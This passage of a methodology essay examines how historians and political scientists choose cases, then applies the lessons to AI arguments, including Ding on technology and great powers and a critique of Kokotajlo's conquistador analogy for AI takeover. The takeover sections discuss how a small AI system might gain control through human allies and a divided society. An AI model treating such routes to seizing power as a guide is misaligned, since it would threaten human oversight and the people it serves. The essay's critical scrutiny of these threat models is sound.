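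| Growth 4 points above the prediction | 2 points | 1% |

On these assumptions, choosing a typical case is only slightly safer than choosing at random. The fast-growing country is far safer for checking whether the mechanism exists, but the effect there is probably twice the average, so a researcher who studied it would overestimate how much schooling usually matters. Hertog adds that the choice is harder for a researcher with no mechanism in mind, because an unusually successful country may have succeeded in its own way, and the researcher could mistake that for the general pattern.

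This advice would suit many arguments about AI, because their authors usually have a mechanism in mind. Someone who thinks competition makes companies neglect safety could begin with a company whose safety record was even worse than its competitive position would predict. If the company's internal documents show no sign that competition affected its safety decisions, we have reason to doubt the mechanism. Evidence that competition did affect them would still not tell us how often this happens.

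### Learning from a deviant case

Researchers usually study a deviant case to find a cause that the claim left out. For Japan, that cause may be its alliance with the United States. The claim could then become that a state with a nuclear-armed rival builds the bomb unless a nuclear ally protects it. Japan fits this version, so it would no longer be deviant.

After revising the claim, we still have to test it, because almost any exception will disappear if we add a condition designed for it. Seawright and Gerring advise applying the new explanation to the rest of the population. South Korea and West Germany also had American protection and built no bomb, as the revised claim predicts. But Britain and France built theirs while they were American allies. American protection may still make a weapons programme less likely, but it does not always prevent one, and an author who had studied only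 Japan would not have learned this.

Deviant cases can also be informative as a group. The eight countries that the democracy equation predicts worst, including Cuba, Iran, Syria and Singapore, were all less democratic than their wealth would suggest. If the errors were random, some should have been in the other direction. Seawright and Gerring take the one-sided errors as a sign that the equation may be incomplete.

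A single deviant case can also refute a claim that allows no exceptions, provided the case lies within the claim's scope. Most claims about AI are weaker. The claim that competition *usually* defeats caution, for example, can be true despite many exceptions.

### Which rules work best?

Two groups of researchers have tested the rules in simulations, where the true effect is known, so each rule's error can be measured. Their results seem to conflict. *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* (Herron and Quinn, 2016) compared nine rules and found that random choice was among the best, while *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research* (Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer, 2019) compared eleven and found that it was among the worst.

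Herron and Quinn's simulated researcher has a population of 10,000 cases, in each of which the cause is either present or absent and the outcome either happened or did not. The researcher picks between one and twenty of them to study closely. According to *Case Selection*, a chapter of the online textbook *Integrated Inferences*, they assume that close study reveals exactly what the cause does in a case. It may produce the outcome, prevent it, or make no difference. The average effect is then easy to calculate:

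average effect = share of cases in which the cause produces the outcome − share in which it prevents the outcome

A researcher with this ability can work like a pollster and simply count. For that reason, choosing cases at random did well, as did choosing diverse or influential ones. For studies of only one or two cases, sorting the population into the four combinations of cause and outcome and drawing from the largest group did about as well. Herron and Quinn found that several other common rules work only in special situations and recommend abandoning them.

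A rule for choosing cases can do better than the others and still give inaccurate estimates. Suppose a cause produces the outcome in 30 per cent of cases and prevents it in 10 per cent, so that its average effect is 20 percentage points. An estimate from five random cases will have a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is larger than the effect itself. With twenty cases, the standard deviation is still about 13 points.

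Plümper and colleagues make nearly the opposite assumption about what close study reveals. Their researcher measures the cause and the outcome in two cases and learns nothing about how one led to the other. The outcome depends on the cause, on one background factor, and on chance:

outcome = 1 × cause + 1 × background factor + chance

The researcher then estimates the effect, whose true value is 1, from the difference between cases A and B:

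estimated effect = (outcome in A − outcome in B) ÷ (cause in A − cause in B)

Plümper and colleagues drew 1,000 populations, usually of 100 cases each, and used every rule to pick a pair of cases from each population. They measured a rule's performance by its root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared distance from the true value. The table gives the results for seven of the eleven rules in three settings. In the second setting, the cause and the background factor are closely correlated (0.9). In the third, the cause varies much less than in the first, so other influences easily hide its effect.

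| How the pair is chosen | Ordinary setting | Cause tied to background | Weak cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 17.35 | 7.42 | 20.80 |
| Outcomes as different as possible | 12.79 | 2.38 | 105.18 |
| Backgrounds as similar as possible | 6.93 | 36.66 | 41.89 |
| Causes and outcomes as different as possible | 2.05 | 1.82 | 56.40 |
| Causes and outcomes different, backgrounds similar | 1.56 | 2.16 | 95.35 |
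| Causes as different as possible | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| Causes different, backgrounds similar | 0.36 | 0.71 | 1.29 |

The rule in the last row is a version of the most similar design, and it did best in all three settings. A variant that weights the cause and the background by their range was about equally good. The rule did much worse when it also used information about the outcome. With a positive effect like this one, if a pair is chosen partly for its large difference in outcome, chance will often have widened the gap, and the researcher attributes the whole difference to the cause. Choosing only from successes also lets the outcome influence the choice, but it makes a cause look weaker, as Collier and Mahoney's example about Italy showed.

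The figures in the table make random choice look worse than it is. Two random cases sometimes have almost the same value on the cause, and dividing by a difference close to zero gives a huge estimate. In this model, the error of a random pair has no finite variance, so the figure in the table depends on the few largest errors among the 1,000 draws. (Another run with the same settings gave 7.30.) The median error is a fairer measure. It is about 1.8 for a random pair and roughly 0.24 for the best rule, so random choice is about seven times worse, rather than the nearly fifty times the table suggests. Random choice is still a poor method, because a random pair gives the wrong direction of the effect about a third of the time, compared with well under 1 per cent for the best rule. When the cause is weak, however, even the best rule gets the direction wrong roughly one time in five.

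The best rule's error fell from 0.52 with a population of 20 cases to 0.36 with 100, because a longer list is more likely to contain a good match. Random choice did not improve as the population grew. Plümper and colleagues also found that the errors of the better rules roughly double if the outcome is recorded only as yes or no. Arguments about AI often use yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a technology caused a disaster or whether a government held back. Recording the number of deaths or the length of the delay would make comparing two cases more reliable.

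The two simulations conflict less than they seem to, since Plümper and colleagues agree that random choice can work with more cases. They differ mainly in what the researcher can learn from a single case. If the documents show clearly what the cause did, the researcher can draw cases at random and count. Otherwise, the researcher needs two cases that differ in the cause and little else. Historians of technology are usually between these extremes, with letters and minutes that show why people made a decision but no record of what would have happened otherwise.

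*Case Selection* models this middle ground, in which evidence from inside a case is useful but inconclusive. In one example, a researcher knows the cause and outcome in six cases, which show a weak positive relation, and assumes that no step has a negative effect. The researcher can look for evidence of the intermediate step in two of the cases. Studying two typical cases, which fit the relation, gives an expected uncertainty (standard deviation) of about 12.3 percentage points in the average effect. Studying two that do not fit gives about 13.2, so typical cases are only slightly better here.

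The chapter also finds that studying one case teaches a researcher nothing about the average effect unless they already know how the steps are connected. We learn little from finding the intermediate step unless we know whether it should make the outcome more or less likely. An author who examines a single arms race to show that competition causes accidents should therefore say in advance what evidence ought to appear in the record, such as engineers warning that a deadline leaves no time for tests.

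Its main conclusion is that no rule for choosing cases is best for every question. One of its numerical examples can be adapted to regulation. Suppose that strict rules always contain the harm from a technology if inspectors can check compliance, and never do if they can't. Without rules, the harm is contained half the time, whether or not inspectors can check compliance. We then learn more from a technology that had no rules and did serious harm than from a success, in which there were rules and the harm was contained. With the success, we already know that inspectors could check compliance, because the rules would otherwise have failed. With the unregulated technology, we would have to find out, and the answer would tell us whether rules would have prevented the harm. Under different assumptions, the success would be the better choice.

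These simulations test how well each rule estimates an effect or confirms a suspected one. Plümper and colleagues say that their results do not apply to research that looks for new ideas. They also assume that the effect is equally strong in every case, which Hertog gives good reasons to doubt. Someone who has no idea why a technology failed should not reject a deviant or extreme case because of these results.

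### What researchers do in practice

Researchers often depart from this advice. In *Cases of Convenience?* (2017), the political scientists Kendra Koivu and Annika Marlen Hinze describe a gap between the methods that textbooks recommend and the way scholars find their cases. Practical considerations such as language skills, contacts and access strongly influence the choice, but scholars tend to present it in published work as if it had followed from the method.

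Readers can check claims that a case is typical or that two cases are similar. For a typical case, they can ask what the general relation is and look for some sign that other cases fit it. For similar cases, they can look for background differences that might explain the result.

The purpose of a study also tends to change along the way. A researcher may choose an extreme case to look for ideas, find one, and then present the same case as a test of it. Seawright and Gerring consider such changes normal and suggest three honest ways to deal with them. The researcher can say plainly that the study was exploratory, add cases that suit the new hypothesis, or drop the parts that are no longer relevant to it. Much writing about AI and history would benefit from the first, which takes only a sentence.

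### Jeffrey Ding on technology and great powers

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses typical and deviant cases to study how technological revolutions change which country has the strongest economy, and draws lessons for the rivalry between the United States and China over AI. The cause is a technological revolution, and the outcome is an *economic power transition*, in which one country overtakes another as the leading economy. The cases can be arranged in a two-by-two table.

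| | Economic power transition | No transition |
|---|---|---|
| Technological revolution | First industrial revolution (Britain rises) and second (the United States rises): *typical* | Third industrial revolution (Japan challenges the United States): *deviant* |
| No technological revolution | Earlier rises of Portugal and the Dutch Republic: *excluded* | Ordinary periods: *excluded* |

Ding compares two mechanisms that could connect a revolution to a transition. In the older account, a country gains by dominating a few *leading sectors*, new and fast-growing industries such as cotton textiles or chemicals. It innovates first, earns monopoly profits, exports its products, and moves ahead quickly. In Ding's account, a country gains by spreading a *general-purpose technology*, one with uses in many industries, more widely than its rivals do. This takes decades and depends less on star scientists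 than on many ordinary engineers with close ties to industry.

These accounts make different predictions about the same events, which a historian can check within each case. If leading sectors are decisive, the gains should come early, be concentrated in a few industries, and go to the country that leads in innovation. If diffusion is decisive, they should come late, appear across the economy, and go to the country that leads in adoption.

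Ding gave several examples in an interview with Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, published as Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022). In the late eighteenth century, Britain developed a process called puddling, which made wrought iron cheap. Iron goods were only a small share of British exports, and the large effect on growth came around 1815, after the iron had made new machinery possible. (How much ordinary British people gained from this growth is a separate dispute.)

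In the second industrial revolution, from 1870 to 1914, Britain, France and Germany had more advanced science than the United States and built sophisticated machine tools. But American companies used machine tools in many more industries to make standard, interchangeable parts. Ding attributes the difference to training. Britain educated too few mechanical engineers. Germany educated many, but taught them theory and kept them apart from industry. In the United States, the Morrill Act of 1862 created public universities to teach the mechanical arts, and the number of universities rose within a few decades from fewer than 20 to more than 100.

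The third case is competition in computers and electronics in the late twentieth century. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, and many people in the 1980s expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it did not. Ding points out that computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy than through Japan's.

| Revolution | Strongest in a leading sector | Spread the general-purpose technology furthest | Finished first |
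|---|---|---|---|
| First | Britain (cotton textiles) | Britain (iron machinery) | Britain |
| Second | Germany (chemicals) | United States (machine tools) | United States |
| Third | Japan (consumer electronics) | United States (computers) | United States |

Britain led in both the leading sectors and adoption during the first industrial revolution, so only the timing and breadth of its growth can distinguish the two accounts. The other two revolutions provide a sharper test because different countries led in each, and the country that led in adoption finished first both times. Japan is a deviant case for the leading-sector account and for the idea that technological revolutions bring power transitions, but it fits Ding's own theory, which predicts that the United States would stay ahead.

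### Does the choice of cases hold up?

One objection is that Ding chose the two typical cases because both the cause and the outcome were present, which resembles the practice Geddes criticised. Anything that Britain in 1800 and the United States in 1900 had in common could look like the reason for their rise. Ding replies that the book asks *how* technological revolutions shift economic power, and that we can observe this process only where a revolution occurred. The rise of the Dutch Republic through trade and shipping, for instance, cannot show whether steam engines and machine tools worked through leading sectors or through diffusion.

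This reply succeeds for choosing between the two mechanisms. Both are meant to explain what happens after a technological revolution, so cases without a revolution would not help to separate them. The outcome also varies, both because the cases include Japan and because several countries competed within each revolution and only one finished first.

The reply does not support any claim about how often industrial revolutions cause transitions. Ding counts two transitions in three revolutions, which is compatible with almost any underlying rate. A causal claim would also have to take into account the excluded cases, such as Portugal and the Dutch Republic, which rose without an industrial revolution. They show that transitions can happen for other reasons, and we would need to know how often they do.

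"Typical" means less here than in Seawright and Gerring's example, where they could compare each country with an equation based on many others. With only three revolutions, there is no general relation from which to measure a residual, so calling the first two typical means little more than that they fit the theory.

Comparisons between countries within each revolution also don't fully follow the rule that did best in Plümper and colleagues' simulations, which is to choose cases that differ in the cause but have similar backgrounds. By 1913 the United States had about twice as many people as Britain, as well as more land, more minerals and a much larger home market. These advantages would have helped its economy even without the Morrill Act, and a large home market is itself a reason to adopt mass production. This objection applies less to the evidence on timing and breadth, because a country's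 size does not explain why growth in Britain came decades after the invention.

Whether Germany counts as a success also depends on how we define the outcome. Princeton University Press, which published the book, describes the second industrial revolution as a time when both America and Germany overtook Britain. Germany's strength in chemicals was not enough for it to finish first, but it did gain ground on the leading power, despite its weak links between engineers and industry. If gaining ground counts as success, Germany's case supports the leading-sector account. China's leaders might be quite satisfied with a result like Germany's.

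Hindsight can also bias the choice of which technology mattered. The decades before 1914 produced electric power, synthetic chemicals, the internal combustion engine and better machine tools, all of which eventually spread through many industries. German companies were strong in several of these. Someone who already knows that the United States won could settle on the technology that Americans adopted fastest. The best protection is to define a general-purpose technology by features that are visible early and apply that definition to every candidate.

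Ding did test part of the theory on more countries. According to its publisher, the book relates training in software engineering to the adoption of computers to examine whether the theory applies beyond the great powers. This supports the first link in the mechanism, from skills to diffusion. The evidence for the second link, from diffusion to economic leadership, still comes from three revolutions.

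Ding's advice on AI uses both links. In the interview, Ding said the American and Chinese governments are too concerned with making breakthroughs first and should do more to help ordinary companies use the technology. Ding suggested, for example, giving small companies vouchers to buy help from universities and leading firms. The history is good evidence that a lead in innovation can fail to produce an economic lead, as happened in Germany and Japan. It is weaker evidence that vouchers would work, because none of the three cases compares countries that had such a policy with similar countries that did not.

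The forecast about timing is more open to doubt. Ding said that, if AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, its effect on national productivity growth might not appear for about four decades, which would be the 2050s counting from the advances of the 2010s. In all three revolutions, people had to learn the new technology and reorganise their work around it, and a shortage of trained people slowed this down. If AI systems come to do much of the engineering themselves, the shortage could matter far less and the delay could be much shorter. We cannot estimate how much shorter from the three revolutions, because human engineers did the adapting in all of them.

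## When an extreme case is informative

Arguments about AI often rely on extreme cases, because the outcomes people fear would themselves be extreme. Someone who wonders whether an AI system could seize a country will look for the most surprising seizures of power on record, not for an ordinary change of government. Seawright and Gerring measure how extreme a case is by its distance from the average of the population:

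extremeness = |value − mean| ÷ standard deviation

In their data on democracy in 1995, the mean score is 2.76 and the standard deviation is 6.92. Qatar and Saudi Arabia scored −10, which is 12.76 below the mean, so their extremeness is 12.76 ÷ 6.92, or 1.84, the highest in the dataset. A country with the top score of 10 has an extremeness of only 1.05, because the mean is on the democratic side of the scale. A case is extreme when its value is rare, whether high or low. Unlike deviance, extremeness can be measured without a causal theory.

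Measuring how extreme a case is requires a population to compare it with. Suppose that one expedition out of n conquers an empire and the rest conquer nothing. The successful expedition is √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, which is 3 if ten expeditions set out and almost 10 if a hundred did. A reader who knows only about the successful expedition doesn't know how many set out, and so can't tell how extreme it was.

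Extreme cases are still useful. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant proved that an accident at one power station could spread radioactive material across a continent. It also exposed a mechanism that might have gone unnoticed in a plant where nothing went wrong. Operators ran a delayed test at very low power, with safety systems switched off, on a reactor with a design flaw that nobody had properly explained to them. Investigators then proposed that an organisation's "safety culture" affects its accident rate, a hypothesis that others could test on airlines and hospitals. Estimating how often reactors explode, however, also requires counting the hundreds that did not.

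Seawright and Gerring know that choosing an extreme outcome looks like the practice Geddes criticised. They defend it for open-ended exploration if the researcher keeps the background cases in mind. A researcher who already has a specific hypothesis should choose cases another way.

### Extreme causes and extreme outcomes

A case can be extreme on the cause or on the outcome. *The Case for Selecting Cases That Are Deviant or Extreme* (Seawright 2016) used statistical models and simulations to test which cases are best for making discoveries. Cases with an extreme value on the main cause, which researchers rarely choose, did best, along with deviant cases. Cases with extreme outcomes, typical cases and most-similar pairs were all much less useful than methodologists had thought.

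One reason is that an extreme outcome usually needs help from many causes, including luck. If cause and outcome are jointly normal with a correlation of ρ, and the outcome in some case is d standard deviations above average, we should expect:

part of d that is due to the cause = ρ² × d

If a cause and an outcome have a correlation of 0.3, and a case is 3 standard deviations above average on the outcome, the cause accounts for 0.27 of those 3 standard deviations and other factors account for 2.73. A researcher who studies this case will mostly be looking at the other factors. The cause's effects should be easier to see in a case that is 3 standard deviations above average on the *cause*.

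In slides for a 2025 course, also called *Case Selection*, Seawright rates the rules by what the researcher hopes to find. A *confounder* is a third factor that affects both the cause and the outcome, making them look more or less closely connected than they are.

| What the researcher hopes to find | Deviant case | Extreme cause | Extreme outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in recording the outcome | Good | Poor | Good |
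| Errors in recording the cause | Mixed | Good | Poor |
| A confounder | Mixed | Good | Good |
| A step between cause and outcome | Good | Good | Mixed |

Large recording errors tend to produce extreme values, so extreme values are a good place to look for errors. Deviant cases are good for finding a step in the mechanism, because the outcome may have differed from the prediction when that step failed or worked unusually well. This departs from the usual advice, summarised by Rohlfing and Starke (2013), to study mechanisms in cases that the general relation predicts well.

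Most famous episodes became famous because their outcomes were extreme. If someone believes that better weapons let small armies conquer large societies, Seawright would advise starting with the best-equipped army, whether or not it won.

### Three conquerors and a takeover by AI

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) draws a lesson about AI from three extreme outcomes. Kokotajlo was arguing against a simple model of conquest, which he described in a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. On this model, a new AI system will start in a laboratory with hardly any money or equipment, so it would need god-like abilities to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

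Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, against his superiors' orders. He found allies among peoples who resented the Aztecs, entered the Aztec capital of Tenochtitlan, took the emperor hostage, and tried to rule through him. When the governor of Cuba sent a larger Spanish force to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove him out with heavy losses. He returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and took the city.

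Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, after an epidemic and a civil war. He invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting, seized him, and gave orders through him for months. He then had Atahualpa killed and allied himself with some of the Inca generals. Fighting continued until 1572. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean in the years after 1506, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannon than he did.

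Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it:

- starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources and power
- has technology and diplomatic skill that are better than its opponents', but not much better
- knows very little about the place it is invading
- is divided against itself

A takeover by a small AI system in mildly favourable circumstances would then be less implausible than many people think. It might work through human allies and better software, without miraculous weapons. Kokotajlo also says that one set of historical cases proves nothing about AI.

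This is mostly a claim about what is possible, and three extreme outcomes are the right sort of evidence for that. But "less implausible" is a judgement about probability, so it matters whether Kokotajlo picked three cases in which the winners were lucky. He anticipates the objection that he cherry-picked and gives three replies.

### One region and one period

The first reply is that all three men came from the same small corner of Europe and lived at the same time, as did dozens of less successful conquerors. Any one great conqueror might have been lucky or a genius, but so many from one place and time suggest a shared advantage.

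Clusters do occur by chance. Suppose we divide history into 100 combinations of region and period, and spectacular conquests are scattered among them at random, averaging one for every two combinations. A combination named in advance has only a 1.4 per cent chance of containing three or more, but the chance that at least one of the hundred does is about 77 per cent. The dozens of lesser conquerors make chance a poor explanation here, though, and few historians doubt that the Iberians had *some* advantage.

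But anything the three men had in common could be that advantage. They all had ocean-going ships, steel and gunpowder, and they came from kingdoms with long experience of conquest. The cases are also not independent. Pizarro probably copied Cortés, as Kokotajlo notes, and Cortés used what earlier expeditions to the Mexican coast had learned. Together, the three cases are closer to one observation of what sixteenth-century Iberians could do than to three observations of what small forces can do.

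### How many expeditions failed?

Kokotajlo's second reply is that the conquistadors rarely failed. The Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas, and both fell. After the talk, someone asked about failures, and Kokotajlo estimated that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. The next table adds some failures and two more successes.

| Expedition | Europeans | Opponents | Result |
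|---|---|---|---|
| Afonso, Malacca, 1511 | About 1,000 | A wealthy trading state | Port captured |
| Afonso, Aden, 1513 | About 1,700 | A walled port | Attack failed |
| Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | About 110 | Maya towns | About half killed; leader died of wounds |
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 at first | Aztec Empire | Conquest |
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | About 300 | Separate chiefdoms | Four men reached Mexico alive |
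| Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 | Inca Empire | Conquest |
| Mendoza, Río de la Plata, 1536 | Over 1,000 | Hunting peoples | Most died within about a year |
| Jiménez de Quesada, Colombia, 1537–38 | Under 200 | Muisca, under two main rulers | Conquest |
| De Soto, southeastern North America, 1539–43 | About 600 | Separate chiefdoms | Leader and about half his men died; no colony |

Five of the nine failed. This is not a base rate, because the nine are not a random sample and there were many others, but the table is enough to reject the claim that failures were few. Archeology Ink's *Soldiers Shot by Native Arrows* covers another failure, the attempt by Tristán de Luna and Ángel de Villafañe to settle Florida, which ended in 1561.

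A defender can reply that most of the failures do not belong on the list. Florida and the Río de la Plata had no empires to conquer, and Mahoney and Goertz would leave out cases in which the outcome was impossible. Hernández de Córdoba is also a weak counterexample, since he had few men and was mainly looking for trade and captives. This defence works for the narrow claim that small forces can conquer *empires*, but not for the claim that they can subdue much larger populations, because the American southeast had plenty of people and de Soto could not subdue them.

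Hernando de Soto's failure is the most informative in the table. He had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, and he spent his share of the Inca treasure on an army that History News Network describes as the best-equipped yet raised for the Americas. He had more than three times as many men as Pizarro and used the same method, taking local rulers hostage. But each chief ruled only a small area, so a hostage was of little use beyond it, and in 1540 one of them, Tascalusa, led him into an ambush. De Soto and Pizarro are close to a most similar pair, because they had similar weapons, methods and experience. The clearest difference was that the Incas had a single ruler whom people across a huge territory obeyed.

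Research on Spanish expeditions in general fits this explanation. *Patterns in Early Spanish Overseas Expansion* (Kicza, 1992) describes capturing the local ruler and governing through the existing hierarchy as the standard Spanish approach from the Canary Islands onwards. Most expeditions had between 250 and 500 men, few with military experience. The expeditions had little success against the desert, mountain and jungle peoples of the frontiers.

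Aden is a more direct problem for Kokotajlo, because Afonso had captured similar targets elsewhere. The port guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, the old spice route to Egypt and Venice, and closing that route was a central Portuguese aim. In 1513 Afonso's men tried to climb the walls, their ladders broke, and he withdrew. Kokotajlo's essay gives that same year as the date Afonso completed his plan. It also states that there were no other Indian Oceans for the Portuguese to fail at conquering, but a Chinese fleet drove them away from the coast near Canton in 1521.

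### A third case found by prediction

Kokotajlo's third reply, the most interesting, explains how Afonso was found. When the essay was still an idea about Cortés and Pizarro, Kokotajlo predicted that similar conquests must have happened elsewhere at about that time, searched for about 20 minutes, and found Afonso, whom Kokotajlo had never heard of. Because the prediction came before the search, Kokotajlo was not simply collecting favourable cases.

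A successful prediction is strong evidence only if it could easily have failed. This one was easy to satisfy, because the new case could come from anywhere in the world and "similar" turned out to include a royal commander who took ports without conquering the empires inland. The search was also for a success, so its result, like the advocate's three disasters, is little evidence of how often such ventures succeeded. A search for disastrous expeditions would have found Narváez at least as quickly. Kokotajlo could have run a harder test by listing all the expeditions of the period, drawing one at random and predicting that it had succeeded.

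### Were these really conquests?

Another objection is that the essay exaggerates what the Europeans gained. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), reviewed in the Asian Review of Books, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that historians have strung together victories from Cortés to the British in Bengal into a false story of continuous Western dominance. Outside the Americas, Europeans held at most some coastal ports until well into the eighteenth century, often because a local ruler allowed it. When Portugal and the Habsburgs sent large armies to North Africa, they lost many men and huge sums of money. The Portuguese fortress at Mombasa fell to the Omanis in 1698. Even in the Americas, Europeans took decades or centuries after their first victories to gain real control.

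Sharman's account supports some of Kokotajlo's lessons. Sharman also thinks that small, semi-private bands carried out most of Europe's expansion and that their weapons gave them no great advantage, at least in Asia. Sharman's *Myths of military revolution* attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to Europeans' deference to powerful states.

But if Portugal kept its position in Asia by deferring to local rulers, Afonso is a poor precedent for a takeover. Sharman's argument also has limits, because Afonso took Goa and Malacca by force, and Goa remained Portuguese until 1961. These ports are examples of a small force seizing and keeping something valuable, but not of one taking control of a large society. The essay's only examples of that are the two American cases, and both involved epidemics.

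### Disease and local allies

Matthew Barnett and others objected that the essay had left out the main cause. Smallpox and other diseases from Europe and Africa killed a large part of the population of Mexico and Peru but few Spaniards, most of whom had acquired immunity in childhood. In tropical Africa, disease mostly killed the invaders, and Barnett pointed out that Europeans conquered little of the region until the late nineteenth century, although many African states were no better armed than the Aztecs.

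Kokotajlo replied that the Spaniards would still have been vastly outnumbered even if disease had killed 90 per cent of their opponents. This reply assumes that a society with a tenth of its people has about a tenth of its strength. Barnett thought that such losses would destroy a society's ability to act together, by killing commanders and leaving fields untended. Kokotajlo added a caveat to the essay, that small forces can do this "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". After reading three long histories, Kokotajlo withdrew the caveat and wrote that the original claims had been correct.

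The order of events in Mexico partly supports both sides. Cortés made his most important alliance, with the city of Tlaxcala, and captured the emperor in 1519, before smallpox arrived. So his opponents were willing to negotiate with him, and his allies were willing to join him, without an epidemic. But in 1520 he lost the emperor and the capital, Tenochtitlan, and was nearly killed. He took the city only after smallpox reached it that autumn and killed the new emperor. Because the part of the conquest before smallpox ended in defeat, it can't show that he would have won without the disease. Peru is even less useful as evidence, because the epidemic came before Pizarro's conquest and probably set off the civil war that he exploited.

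Disease alone was clearly not enough for a small force to take over a country. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but no group of a few hundred foreigners took over France. Kokotajlo's best evidence that disease was unnecessary is Afonso, who had no help from it, but his case shows only that a small force could capture ports without an epidemic.

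A better case is Bengal in 1757. Robert Clive, an officer of the English East India Company, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against some 50,000. He had secretly persuaded Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, to hold back his troops, and then put him on the throne. Within a decade the Company was collecting the taxes of one of the richest regions in the world. No epidemic had weakened Bengal beforehand. Plassey is also selected for its outcome, but that is acceptable when the claim is only that something is possible.

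Plassey also resembles the other conquests in the role of local allies. In the final attack on Tenochtitlan, Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of Cortés's army. The Tlaxcalans and others were fighting their own war against the Aztecs, and with them Cortés had roughly as many warriors as his enemies. The simple model that Kokotajlo attacks is therefore wrong about what a conqueror needs at the start, but it may be right that the winning side needs comparable strength by the end. Kokotajlo largely accepts this. The June talk describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing in more allies for the next.

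One expedition in the table failed in one place and recovered in another. According to Kicza, after Mendoza's colony on the Río de la Plata collapsed, the survivors fled upriver to the Guaraní, who were under constant attack from their neighbours and welcomed the Spaniards as allies. The Spaniards founded the town of Asunción, which lasted.

The size of the technological advantage is harder to settle. Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012) reproduces a passage by the historian Matthew Restall, who writes that cannon were few and hard to move and that powder often became too damp to fire. Kicza agrees that guns mattered little but thinks steel weapons gave the Spaniards a great advantage at close quarters. When Pizarro seized Atahualpa at Cajamarca, his men killed thousands of the emperor's mostly unarmed attendants and lost almost nobody. Kokotajlo counters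 that if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors and trained them, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. That seems right, but it shows only that equipment was not enough. De Soto's expedition is better evidence of this because it really happened.

The lesson about division is weaker than it looks. Kicza explains that Spanish expeditions normally disowned the governor who sponsored them once they found somewhere rich, so Cortés's rebellion was ordinary. But Kicza also describes the early campaigns in Paraguay, in which factions fought each other and deposed or killed their governors. Some groups won despite their quarrels, but others may have failed because of them.

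### The claim that survives

The evidence supports a narrower version of Kokotajlo's claim. A small force with moderate advantages can gain control of a much larger society if it can win over part of that society, especially where it can capture or replace a central ruler. Kokotajlo was right to doubt the caveat about chaos, since Cortés found allies before the epidemic and Clive did not need an epidemic at all. But the original claim still needed a condition, and division within the society under attack fits the cases better than chaos.

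This version refutes the claim that a takeover is impossible unless the attacker *starts* with more power than everyone else combined. It doesn't show that moderate advantages are usually enough, or that they would have been enough in Mexico and Peru without disease. We also can't use it to estimate the probability of a takeover by AI. If we count only attempts on the two great American empires, both succeeded, but two attempts that each had only a 22 per cent chance of success would both succeed about 5 per cent of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

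A list of all comparable expeditions would help with the rest. It could include every armed European expedition between 1492 and 1600 that tried to take territory from a larger population. For each, a historian would record the number of men, horses and ships, the leader's experience, any epidemic, the form of local government, and the allies available at the start, and only then look up the result. The list would have to include obscure ventures. *Extending Conquest History* describes one in which the Welsers, a German banking family, hired Nikolaus Federmann to conquer part of northern South America in 1530.

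With perhaps a hundred such expeditions, we could compare those that were helped by an epidemic with those that were not, and those that faced a single ruler with those that faced many. We could also check whether better-armed expeditions did better against similar opponents, which we cannot learn from three winners. Some causes would remain hard to separate. In the Americas, the large states were also densely populated, so disease spread fastest in the places that had an emperor to capture.

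## When the first adopter is informative

A *first adopter* is the country or actor that went through a change before anyone else. Cortés was one, because he had no earlier conquest of an American empire to copy, whereas Pizarro could copy him. Historical arguments about AI are dominated by two first adopters, Britain, which industrialised first, and the United States, which built nuclear weapons first. They appeal to people who write about AI because nobody has been through an AI transition before. But first adopters differ from the countries that follow them in at least three ways.

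The first adopters were first because their conditions were unusual. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, argues that British wages were so high compared with the cost of machinery that it was profitable to invent labour-saving machines. An early example was the spinning jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once. According to Allen's estimates, which Crafts (2014) discusses in *Industrialization*, buying a jenny in the 1770s earned a return of 38 per cent in England and 2.5 per cent in France, and lost 5.2 per cent in India. If Allen is right, Britain is an unrepresentative case for studying how new technology affects jobs, because the high relative wages that made it first could also have affected how its workers fared.

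Crafts isn't fully convinced. A jenny would have earned a return of about 29.5 per cent in Philadelphia, and it would already have been profitable at the English wages of 1650, more than a century before James Hargreaves invented it. Crafts thinks luck helped determine when, and perhaps where, the key inventions appeared. Britain is more representative if luck mattered more. Suppose that 20 countries could have been first, and that the order depended on conditions and luck, both following bell curves. Without luck, the first country's conditions should be about 1.9 standard deviations above average. If luck accounts for half the variance, the figure is 1.3, and if it accounts for nine-tenths, 0.6.

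First adopters also have no example to copy. British inventors spent decades improving their spinning machines. Manufacturers on the continent adopted the machines once they were profitable even where wages were low, so they started with the most advanced models. Governments and voters could learn from Britain too. Friedrich Engels's account of the misery in Manchester appeared in German in Leipzig in 1845, when Germany still had few factory towns. Being first is a matter of degree, however. Allen describes eighteenth-century Britain as trying to catch up with the Dutch, and O'Brien, in *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?*, points out that Lancashire's cotton industry drew on skills from India, the Ottoman Empire, Sweden and France.

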